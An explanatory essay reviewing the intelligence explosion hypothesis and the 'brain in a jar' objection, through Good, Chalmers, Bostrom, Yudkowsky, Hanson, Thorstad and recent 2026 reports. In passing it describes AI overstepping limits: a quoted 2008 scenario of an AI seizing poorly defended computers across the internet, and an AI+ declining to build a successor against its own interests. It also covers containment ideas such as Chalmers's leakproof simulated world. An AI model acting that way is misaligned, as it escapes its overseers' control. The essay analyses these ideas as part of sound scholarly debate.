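# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and the picture of a brain in a jar that makes itself smarter

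## What do "intelligence explosion" and "brain in a jar" mean?

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the claim that once machines can design better machines, each generation will speed up the development of the next, and machine intelligence will soon far exceed human intelligence. The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its standard form in the 1960s. Many people know it as "the singularity", a term the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced to the discussion in 1983. Critics often object that the hypothesis depends on a false picture of intelligence as a "brain in a jar", a single mind that rewrites itself to become vastly smarter, with little help from the outside world.

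Researchers writing within months of one another in 2026 used "intelligence explosion" in such different senses that one group could see an explosion under way where another saw none. The "brain in a jar" picture combines assumptions that can be true or false independently of one another.

### Good's statement of the idea

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers mostly call this a superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make.

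The passage ends by saying that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings often leave out this condition. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, stops the quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010), where he was interested in the structure of the argument and didn't need the condition. Vinge did quote it in *Technological Singularity* (1993), and complained that Good had not followed up the disturbing part. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

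Most of Good's paper concerns brains. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess what principles later machines would follow once machines were designing them. The famous passage also gives no rate of improvement. Good had been a little more definite about the rate three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he explained "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science, imagined medicine making giant strides every month, and guessed 1978 as the date.

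### How an AI system is made, and what it means to improve one

Good had to speculate about how anyone would build such a machine. Developers now build all the leading AI systems through broadly the same process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes that process in stages.

The core of a system is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are called weights. During training, developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has learned patterns that no programmer wrote into it.

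Developers first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train a model on this data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model with curated examples of good work or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer it can operate, turning it into an agent that can pursue a task over many steps. By early 2026, the resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

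All of this requires compute, meaning computing hardware and time on it. The finished model needs compute each time somebody uses it, training needs a great deal more, and so do experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

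How developers spend their days helps explain that proportion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by the company behind the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Big new ideas come years apart. In between, staff scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

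"Improving an AI" can therefore mean several ordinary things. A developer can buy more chips and train a larger model. It can find better data, or set better practice problems for reinforcement learning. It can let the finished model work through more intermediate steps before answering, which uses more compute per answer. Or it can find a training method that reaches the same ability with less compute, which economists call an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

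An AI system that helps with any of this is helping to make better AI systems. If the improved systems then help more, that is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, which can be fast or slow. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human help. A small example of the broad sense is a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model, and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats the process. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

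A modern AI system's abilities are mostly in its weights, and nobody yet knows how to edit weights the way a programmer edits a program. In practice, a system that "rewrites itself" would change the training recipe and then run more training, which requires chips and data.

### Three meanings of "intelligence explosion"

The strictest current definition of an intelligence explosion, given by the economists Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026, is that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers shows how this is mathematically possible with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the hypothesis. Suppose computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six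 months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each round also makes the designers 10% more intelligent, their intelligence passes every finite level by the same date.

Chalmers adds that physics would cut the process short. Cunningham and colleagues mostly use a more modest concept, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They also point out that machines could be able to design better machines, as Good supposed, without producing either result, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. The next section covers the further premises the argument needs.

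*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) uses a much less demanding definition, which does not involve infinity. It defines an explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the paper's co-authors, as are staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

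A case they work through shows how similar these two definitions are and how much they differ. In it, AI systems have taken over all AI research. The quality of AI software doubles in the first four and a half months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, a figure drawn from historical estimates. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start. At ten times the starting pace, a year's worth of advances takes about five weeks, which Chan and colleagues would call an explosion.

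If the same pattern continued forever, the infinitely many remaining doublings would fit into roughly the next two months, and software quality would pass every finite level around month 19. Only something like that would meet the strict definition, and Chan and colleagues argue that it cannot happen, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. If the pattern instead held for 17 months and then hit a physical limit, the same events would count as an intelligence explosion under the other definition but not under the strict one.

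A third usage does not depend on the rate of progress. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay that also appeared in *Science*, uses the phrase for the emergence of a "new, socially aggregated unit of cognition", meaning a group or institution that can do intellectual work beyond any of its members. It counts human language and the invention of writing among the earlier explosions. Under this usage, a transition that took centuries would qualify, while a single program that made ten years of progress in one might not if it didn't lead to a new kind of collective.

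On this understanding of the term, Evans and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the explosion is in a sense already here, visible in the ways people and AI agents have begun to work together. Six months later, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed to set one off. These claims can both be true because they use "intelligence explosion" in different senses.

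Of the three, the compression of years into months is closest to what Good had in mind in 1962, and most of the recent measurements bear on it. From here on, "intelligence explosion" without a qualifier means this compression. The definition is a little vague. Chan and colleagues admit that it is tricky to say precisely what would count as an intelligence explosion, and "years of advances" depends on how AI progress is measured, which nobody has fully settled.

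### What the brain in a jar assumes

The image of a brain in a jar recalls an old philosophical thought experiment in which a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the AI researcher François Chollet have both used versions of it to argue against the intelligence explosion. Evans and colleagues criticize much the same idea, which they describe as "a single, titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence". This description combines at least three claims: that the mind is isolated, that there is only one, and that it is self-sufficient.

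Isolation is the assumption that the mind needs few experiments, little new data and little cooperation from people while it improves. This does not hold for the whole life of a present-day system, which starts by learning from an enormous stock of human writing. It is unclear how much new data, experimentation and human help the later improvements require, and the amount may well vary by subject. A program that speeds up training code can test and time a change within the data centre. In biology, as Chan and colleagues note, progress may have to wait for feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

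Singleness is the assumption that one mind does the improving, so that what matters is how clever that mind is. If several minds do it, their number, their differences and how they divide the work matter too. Minds can be hard to count, however. Good expected intelligent machines to communicate with one another, and thought that once the link between them was close enough, whether to call them one machine or many would be "a matter of definition". It is similarly unclear whether a thousand copies of one model, each running a different experiment, are one mind or many.

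Self-sufficiency is the assumption that a mind can make itself smarter just by rewriting its own software, without more chips, power stations or money. The corresponding idea in current research is a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues concentrate on it because improved software can be used right away to make the next improvement, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Good did not always assume self-sufficiency. In 1962 he suggested that a machine too selfish to design its own replacement might improve itself by becoming larger, which would require more hardware.

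One of these assumptions can hold without the others. A sealed-off system whose owners keep adding new chips is isolated but not self-sufficient. A large population of AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips could be self-sufficient in software. If its members also talk to customers and order laboratory tests, it is neither a single system nor isolated. Evidence against one assumption may not count against the other two, so each needs its own test, and the sections below cover them in turn.

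An intelligence explosion doesn't require any of them either. In one possible industry, millions of AI systems devise algorithms and chips, people and robots build the factories, and the revenue pays for the next round. If that industry made ten years of AI progress in one, it would have produced an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, though nothing in it would resemble a brain in a jar. Similarly, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who defended the hypothesis, declined to assume that early AIs would sit in one place or be easy to "disembody". They concluded that objections to those ideas are not objections to the possibility of an explosion.

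The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't address how fast the process would go. The process may have to wait for any experiment, chip delivery or human decision it depends on. Even if all three assumptions held and the mind had nothing to wait for, an explosion might not follow, because each improvement could be harder to find than the one before.

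## How does the standard argument for a runaway work?

Good argued in a single sentence that one clever machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. His reasoning shows at most that each machine could design a better one. It doesn't show how much better the next machine would be, how long it would take to build, or whether the series would go far enough to leave human intelligence behind. Later defenders of the hypothesis added premises to fill these gaps.

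### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers set the argument out in explicit steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
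2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. These cautious definitions make the conclusion weaker than an intelligence explosion in the sense used here. If going from AI+ to AI++ took thirty years, premise 3 would be true even though years of progress had not been compressed into months.

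Good took premises 1 and 2 for granted, since his definition began with a machine already beyond the best human minds. Chalmers argues for both. He says the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, meaning to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Many critics have attacked this part of the argument, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and questions what comes afterwards.

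Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ requires the first human-level AI to come from an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain more accurately only gets closer to the original brain. Programming and machine learning qualify because programmers can nearly always improve a program or extend a learning process. Present-day training fits this description well. Chalmers finds it implausible that human intelligence happens to be a ceiling that engineers can reach but not pass, as an opponent could claim. It would be an odd coincidence if it were.

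### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 contains Good's own reasoning, and it is where Chalmers has to add the most. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. If each machine can then build one 10% more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. Suppose instead that each gain is half the size of the one before: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Every machine still designs a better one, for ever, just as Good said, but none is ever even 22% more intelligent than the people who built the first.

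Chalmers rules out this disappointing series with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the most promising place to resist the argument. When he replied in 2012 to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

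The thesis depends on how one measures intelligence. A quantity that goes 10, 100, 1,000 on an ordinary scale goes 1, 2, 3 on a logarithmic one, so the same history can look explosive or steady. Chalmers restricts the argument to scales that fit our ordinary judgements about intelligence. He also offers a version that doesn't refer to intelligence at all. It requires only that systems with more of some ability, such as programming, be proportionately better at building systems with that ability. Programming ability would then explode, and so would any other ability that rises with it. It is an open question which abilities those are, and Chalmers allows that programming might improve rapidly while the ability to solve social problems or make peace did not improve.

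His evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and gives Alan Turing as an example. He says a relatively small difference in design ability meant that Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, and sceptics readily agree that returns can be high at the start. He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Thorstad supposes that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't link the two. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

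Using Chalmers's other version and talking about design ability throughout is a good answer to the complaint about sliding. To speed up its research, an AI company needs a system that is good at AI research, whether or not it is intelligent in some general sense, and people can test for that ability. I don't see an equally good answer to the complaint about relying on one early example.

Chalmers narrows the claim. The thesis has to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. But Turing's success is little evidence of whether the thesis would still hold at the fiftieth generation.

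Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it shows only what machines could do. Each of Chalmers's premises carries the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems. War could be a defeater, as could a shortage of energy or money. People might decline to build AI+ or forbid it, and an AI+ might realise that creating a successor was against its own interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters like these are the most likely. When he discussed active prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try it, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

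Chalmers notes that a shortage of resources can count either as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the ability. Someone who thinks that self-improving software would spend most of its time waiting for chips could therefore fully accept his qualified conclusion and still expect no runaway.

### How difficulty sets the pace

Chalmers says little about timing, beyond observing that AI+ systems would run on much faster hardware than a brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom deals with speed directly in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he proposes this relation:

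Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. It can come from the system itself, from the project that runs it, or from the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, or how much effort one more unit of intelligence takes. Bostrom calls the formula "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms. The researcher Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group guide to his chapter, calls it true by definition. The formula is therefore no evidence for an explosion. Whether one happens depends on how effort and difficulty change as the system improves.

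A small example shows how much they matter. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and does all the work of improving itself, with an effort equal to its intelligence. Its intelligence initially grows at a rate of one unit a year. The table shows how long it takes to reach various levels.

| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
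| falls in proportion | 6 months | 9 months | 10½ months | just under 12 months |
| stays constant | 8 months | 17 months | 25 months | 6.9 years |
| rises with its square root | 10 months | 2 years | 3.7 years | 61 years |
| rises in proportion | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years | 999 years |

With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential and intelligence doubles about every eight months. With falling recalcitrance, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and intelligence passes every finite level by twelve months. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, the system gains more units each year than the year before, but each doubling takes longer. Growth therefore accelerates in absolute terms but slows in percentage terms, a distinction Thorstad also draws. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains a constant one unit a year, even though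 the effort applied to improving it keeps increasing.

In Bostrom's example of an explosion, people at first apply constant effort to improving a system, and its capacity doubles every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance is falling in proportion. Eventually the system contributes as much effort as everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover, capacity has grown a thousandfold and is heading towards infinity. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration and expects physical limits to interrupt the growth.

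The bottom row of the table resembles a model in Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), where effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence and growth settles to a constant rate. Benthall mistakenly writes that Bostrom doesn't mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. Bostrom says that recalcitrance often rises as people use up the easiest improvements, and argues that a fast takeoff could still happen if effort grew quickly enough.

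Benthall gives a reason to expect the rise. Much of intelligence is prediction, and a system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve in only a few ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without evidence. That leaves new hardware and new data, which a program cannot get by rewriting itself. The argument shows that there is a limit to what rewriting can achieve, but not how high that limit is. If it were a thousand times the human level, there would still be plenty of room for an explosion below it.

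### How much of each gain comes back

The table assumes that all of the system's intelligence goes back into improving it. An AI can use its intellectual work to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more intellectual work. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the yield from this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treats its size as the main issue.

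To illustrate, he describes the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi supervised in Chicago in December 1942. A uranium atom that splits emits neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. The reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes.

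The growth was that slow only because the pile depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that come out late. If the pile had reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,150 rounds in both cases, but the rounds are roughly a thousand times shorter without the late neutrons. For AI, the length of a round corresponds to the generation time, which is the time one system takes to help make its successor. A modest return can produce very fast growth if the rounds are short, while even a large return can produce slow growth if each round has to wait for a new chip factory. If k and the length of a round both stay constant, growth is merely exponential. Doublings come faster and faster only if the return rises or the rounds shorten.

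Yudkowsky uses the comparison to sort out what people believe. He says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. Fermi could also predict when his pile would go critical because he understood neutrons, and nobody understands nearly as well how hard it is to improve a mind.

People who expect what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle" put k well below 1. For many problems in computer science, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. A million units of work might then yield 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 would raise the yield to only about 6.000003. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy during decades of roughly exponential growth. AI gradually takes over more of the economy's intellectual work and growth speeds up, perhaps until the economy doubles every year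 or even every month.

Yudkowsky himself defends the "intelligence explosion", with k well above 1 and short rounds. He argues that evolution did not need exponentially more effort to get from earlier hominids to modern humans. He adds that people then produced agriculture, science and computers although they could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve itself. He admits that his summary of the evolutionary evidence is "incredibly oversimplified". Even a fuller summary would be about how hard the job was for natural selection, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers or machines.

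Familiar technologies already feed back into their own development, usually weakly. Grace imagines Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google saves 0.05% of its working time, and the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998. He thinks it would be "way off base" to expect chip progress to fall to anything like its 1998 rate. The feedback would be much stronger for an AI that did nearly all the work of AI research, because an improvement would affect nearly all of that work instead of 0.5% of it. A system that did half the work would fall in between, because people would still set the pace of the other half.

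### Are there grounds for expecting low recalcitrance?

Bostrom writes that a takeoff "will likely be explosive" if it happens at all, although he does not exclude a slow one. He expects effort to grow, at first because a promising system attracts money and researchers, and later because the system helps improve itself. He also gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level.

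Some of these concern resources that a new system could quickly use. Once scientists had emulated one human brain, programmers could start tinkering with the copy. A machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A project with a working system could buy more computers and run more copies. Thorstad finds such improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would be large and sustained enough to produce superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent.

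In hindsight, I think a better objection came from a participant in Grace's reading group, who argued that developers would probably have used up these reserves before their system reached human level.

A machine that could read at great speed would probably have read most of the internet already. Language models support this, since their training already uses much of the internet and huge numbers of chips.

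Bostrom also suggests that human-level AI might be waiting on a single missing insight, and that a system that gained it would leap past us. Or a system's general reasoning might improve unnoticed while its specialised routines still gave better answers, then suddenly overtake them. Thorstad replies that these scenarios restate the hope behind the hypothesis without adding evidence for it. Bostrom's defenders can say that he was answering people who assume that going beyond the human level must be harder than reaching it. A possible counterexample is enough to show that this assumption is unsafe, but Thorstad is right that it doesn't show an explosion is likely.

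The economist Robin Hanson questions whether a single breakthrough could improve intelligence as a whole. In a passage quoted in Miles Brundage's review of *Superintelligence*, he describes intelligence as a name for having many good mental modules, so that "there's no one place to improve it". Machine learning is a partial counterexample, because a better training method can improve a model at many tasks at once.

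The only historical data Bostrom appeals to is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. His example of an explosion assumes that capacity has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising, and that Bostrom's model, given the correct inputs, would not produce even exponential growth.

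The correction about effort weakens the argument less than Thorstad suggests. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity by about three million, and the number of transistors added each year grows by the same factor. If effort rose only eighteenfold, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed to add one more unit, so by this measure recalcitrance fell by the same factor, and his equation still produces an explosion.

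Thorstad's other objection, that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of transistors, is the damaging one. If it did, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. If each doubling of transistors instead adds one equal step of intelligence, Moore's law delivered the same number of steps every year, but the effort needed for each step, or recalcitrance, rose eighteenfold. The same record therefore supports a runaway if intelligence is proportional to transistor count and a fizzle if it rises one step per doubling. Choosing between them requires knowing how much more AI research a system can do when its capacity doubles.

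### Would the acceleration last?

Thorstad argues more broadly that the hypothesis requires fast growth to continue while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude, and that growth seldom stays fast for that long. A famous 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. He says that predicting a sustained explosion is an extraordinary claim, which requires extraordinary evidence. Bostrom concedes that such a rapid transformation has no precedent "outside myth and religion".

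The best reply is that an explosion need not last so long. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do, in ways that matter for safety, within a short time. This reply abandons Bostrom's curve towards infinity, but years of progress could still be compressed into months, even if growth later levelled off as population growth has.

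The same reply weakens Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits. He observes that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. That would keep growth from becoming infinite, but a tenfold speed-up of AI research would still compress years of advances into months. Physical limits likewise guarantee that growth will end, but they don't determine how far away that end is.

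Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond after someone has caught the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find, but it can increase the research effort. Moore's law continued through the eighteenfold fall in research productivity because companies kept adding people and money. In a self-improving system, each improvement would add research effort, so progress could accelerate even as ideas became harder to find. That would depend on whether the effort grew faster than the difficulty.

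Thorstad's remaining evidence is that large increases in computing power produce only small increases in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing brought roughly linear gains. But this pattern may depend on the scales used to measure performance. On the Elo scale used in chess, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to offer a better measure, and the obvious candidate is the amount of useful AI research a system can do.

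In an online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper, a critic made much the same objection, that giving a chatbot twice the thinking time doesn't make its answers twice as good. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an automated researcher would work on many tasks in parallel instead of trying to make one answer more accurate. The critic expected a company staffed by copies of one engineer to share all her blind spots. Both may be right if each of the first few copies adds nearly as much as another researcher and later copies add less.

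The argument therefore depends mainly on the proportionality thesis. Applied to AI research, the thesis is that when AI systems get better at research, the extra research they do improves their successors by at least as large a proportion. Bostrom needs it for intelligence to turn into effort faster than recalcitrance rises, and Yudkowsky's k is a measure of it. Chalmers supported it with the example of Turing, Bostrom with a questionable reading of Moore's law and Yudkowsky with human evolution, but none of these measures AI systems doing AI research. Thorstad shows that the philosophical arguments don't establish the thesis, but he doesn't show that it is false, because his examples of declining productivity come from fields where discoveries did not produce more researchers.

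## Did the hypothesis's defenders mean an isolated mind?

Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the scenario, expected one small project to overtake the rest of the world and to need little hardware to do it. The brain in a jar is a fair picture of his view in those respects, but he thought the mind would need things from outside. He expected the project to draw on published science and thought its AI could take what it needed from the internet. Other defenders accept fewer of the picture's assumptions, and since about 2023 most of the discussion has been about something else.

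### Seed AI

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. Chollet later described a seed AI as a first system with general problem-solving abilities slightly above human level, which would start designing better AIs and soon leave people far behind. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more or less what he had meant.

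Yudkowsky explained why self-editing mattered so much to him in a June 2008 blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that everything that had ever designed anything on Earth had left its own workings almost unchanged. Natural selection shapes genes, but genes have seldom changed how selection works, sexual reproduction being one of the rare exceptions. People invented science with brains much like those of the first farmers. An AI that fully understood its own source code, however, could change the part of itself that does the designing. It would have to be capable already, because a weak system would gain no more from access to its code than a chimpanzee would from the chance to rewrite its own brain.

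This argument is about what the system can change, and it doesn't require the system to be cut off from information. Hanson objected on other grounds. If changes to the designing process matter most, he replied, the largest accelerations in history should coincide with them, yet the arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar amounts. He added that writing, which Yudkowsky counted among the great improvements in thinking, more plausibly resulted from farming than caused it. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into the post, and that he hadn't even thought of farming when considering major innovations.

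History is a weak test here because nothing in it could edit itself as thoroughly as a seed AI could. Hanson's other point, that being able to rewrite oneself doesn't necessarily bring the wisdom to do it usefully, has held up better. A present-day model with full access to its own weights would have this problem, since nobody yet knows how to edit weights directly.

By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred to talk about "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further improvement, and he treated self-improvement as only one contributor to that growth. His reply to Chollet mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days taught itself to play Go far better than any human, without redesigning itself.

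### One basement against the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about "foom", their word for an AI's sudden rise to overwhelming power, on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. In November 2008 Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose staff make tools that help them make better tools. The company sells almost nothing and keeps its main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

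Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and the team dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the difference between Engelbart's team and the human brain, which did let humans take over the world, was largely how quickly each could turn its output into new resources for itself.

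In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described his scenario as a "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen from someone else. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he pictured a small team that finds new deep insights, combines them with published ones, and works in its basement until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Information would flow into the basement but not out. He told the audience that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would release theirs.

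Hanson thought the disagreement was about architecture versus content. Architecture is a mind's basic design, and content is the facts, routines, strategies and other things it has picked up. He compared a mind to New York, which is a great city because of the many specific things people do there. A better-planned city built in the desert would attract few residents. A new AI in a basement would likewise have little content, while its competitors in the world economy had spent thousands of years accumulating content and trading it with one another. To catch up alone, the AI would need an almost inconceivable advantage at learning.

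Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. His main evidence was a comparison with chimpanzees, which have almost exactly the same brain areas as people and have had only about five million years to diverge from them. Yet chimpanzees don't outperform people in any branch of science by having more relevant knowledge. A fairly small difference in design therefore seemed to matter more than any amount of knowledge. He guessed that researchers were about ten major insights short of understanding intelligence, and that one or two might put a project far ahead. He also thought AI projects were more like species, each with its own genes, than like trading nations, because they wrote their own code and borrowed little from each other.

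Hanson instead attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture, which language had made precise enough to accumulate. He argued that if a group of people with somewhat better brains went to live by themselves in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them. Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't settle whether the advantage came from better brains or richer culture, because the human line acquired both and nobody can observe one without the other.

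The two men disagreed less about speed. Hanson granted that machines would take over more and more mental work and that the world economy might then grow much faster, but he doubted that one project would collect the gains. If emulated brains ran twenty times as fast as biological ones, but no team could run them more cheaply than its rivals, growth would speed up everywhere without giving anyone a local lead. Hanson thus rejected isolation, singleness and self-sufficiency but still allowed for something close to an intelligence explosion.

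Later developments favour Hanson's view of how capable AI would come about. In 2011 he attributed most successes in AI to cheaper hardware and to better ways of combining many small contributions, while Yudkowsky did not think AI could be solved just by using more computers. Today's leading systems depend on both huge numbers of chips and a vast stock of human writing. Yudkowsky deserves some credit on content, however. Hanson cited Doug Lenat, whose Cyc project set out to give a computer a vast store of knowledge and still didn't learn fast. Yudkowsky had suggested that a new kind of system might simply take its content from the internet, and a general learning method later did roughly that.

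Yudkowsky clearly accepted the assumption of singleness, at least in the sense that one project would do the improving. He also accepted most of the assumption of self-sufficiency. He expected the first working prototype to run on an ordinary two-gigahertz processor and to make large gains by experimenting on its own mental processes. He didn't expect it to stay on that hardware, though, and one of his 2008 comments describes an AI that seizes poorly defended computers across the internet. On isolation, he thought such a system would need information but not society's cooperation.

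### Chalmers's sealed world

Chalmers, a leading defender of the hypothesis, did propose keeping AI in something like a jar. He suggested that developers create the first human-level AIs, and the first ones above that level, inside a simulated world, where they could act freely but could not act directly on our world. People would watch how the AIs behaved and connect them to our world only if they seemed benign. Chalmers called the ideal version, from which nothing escapes, a "leakproof singularity".

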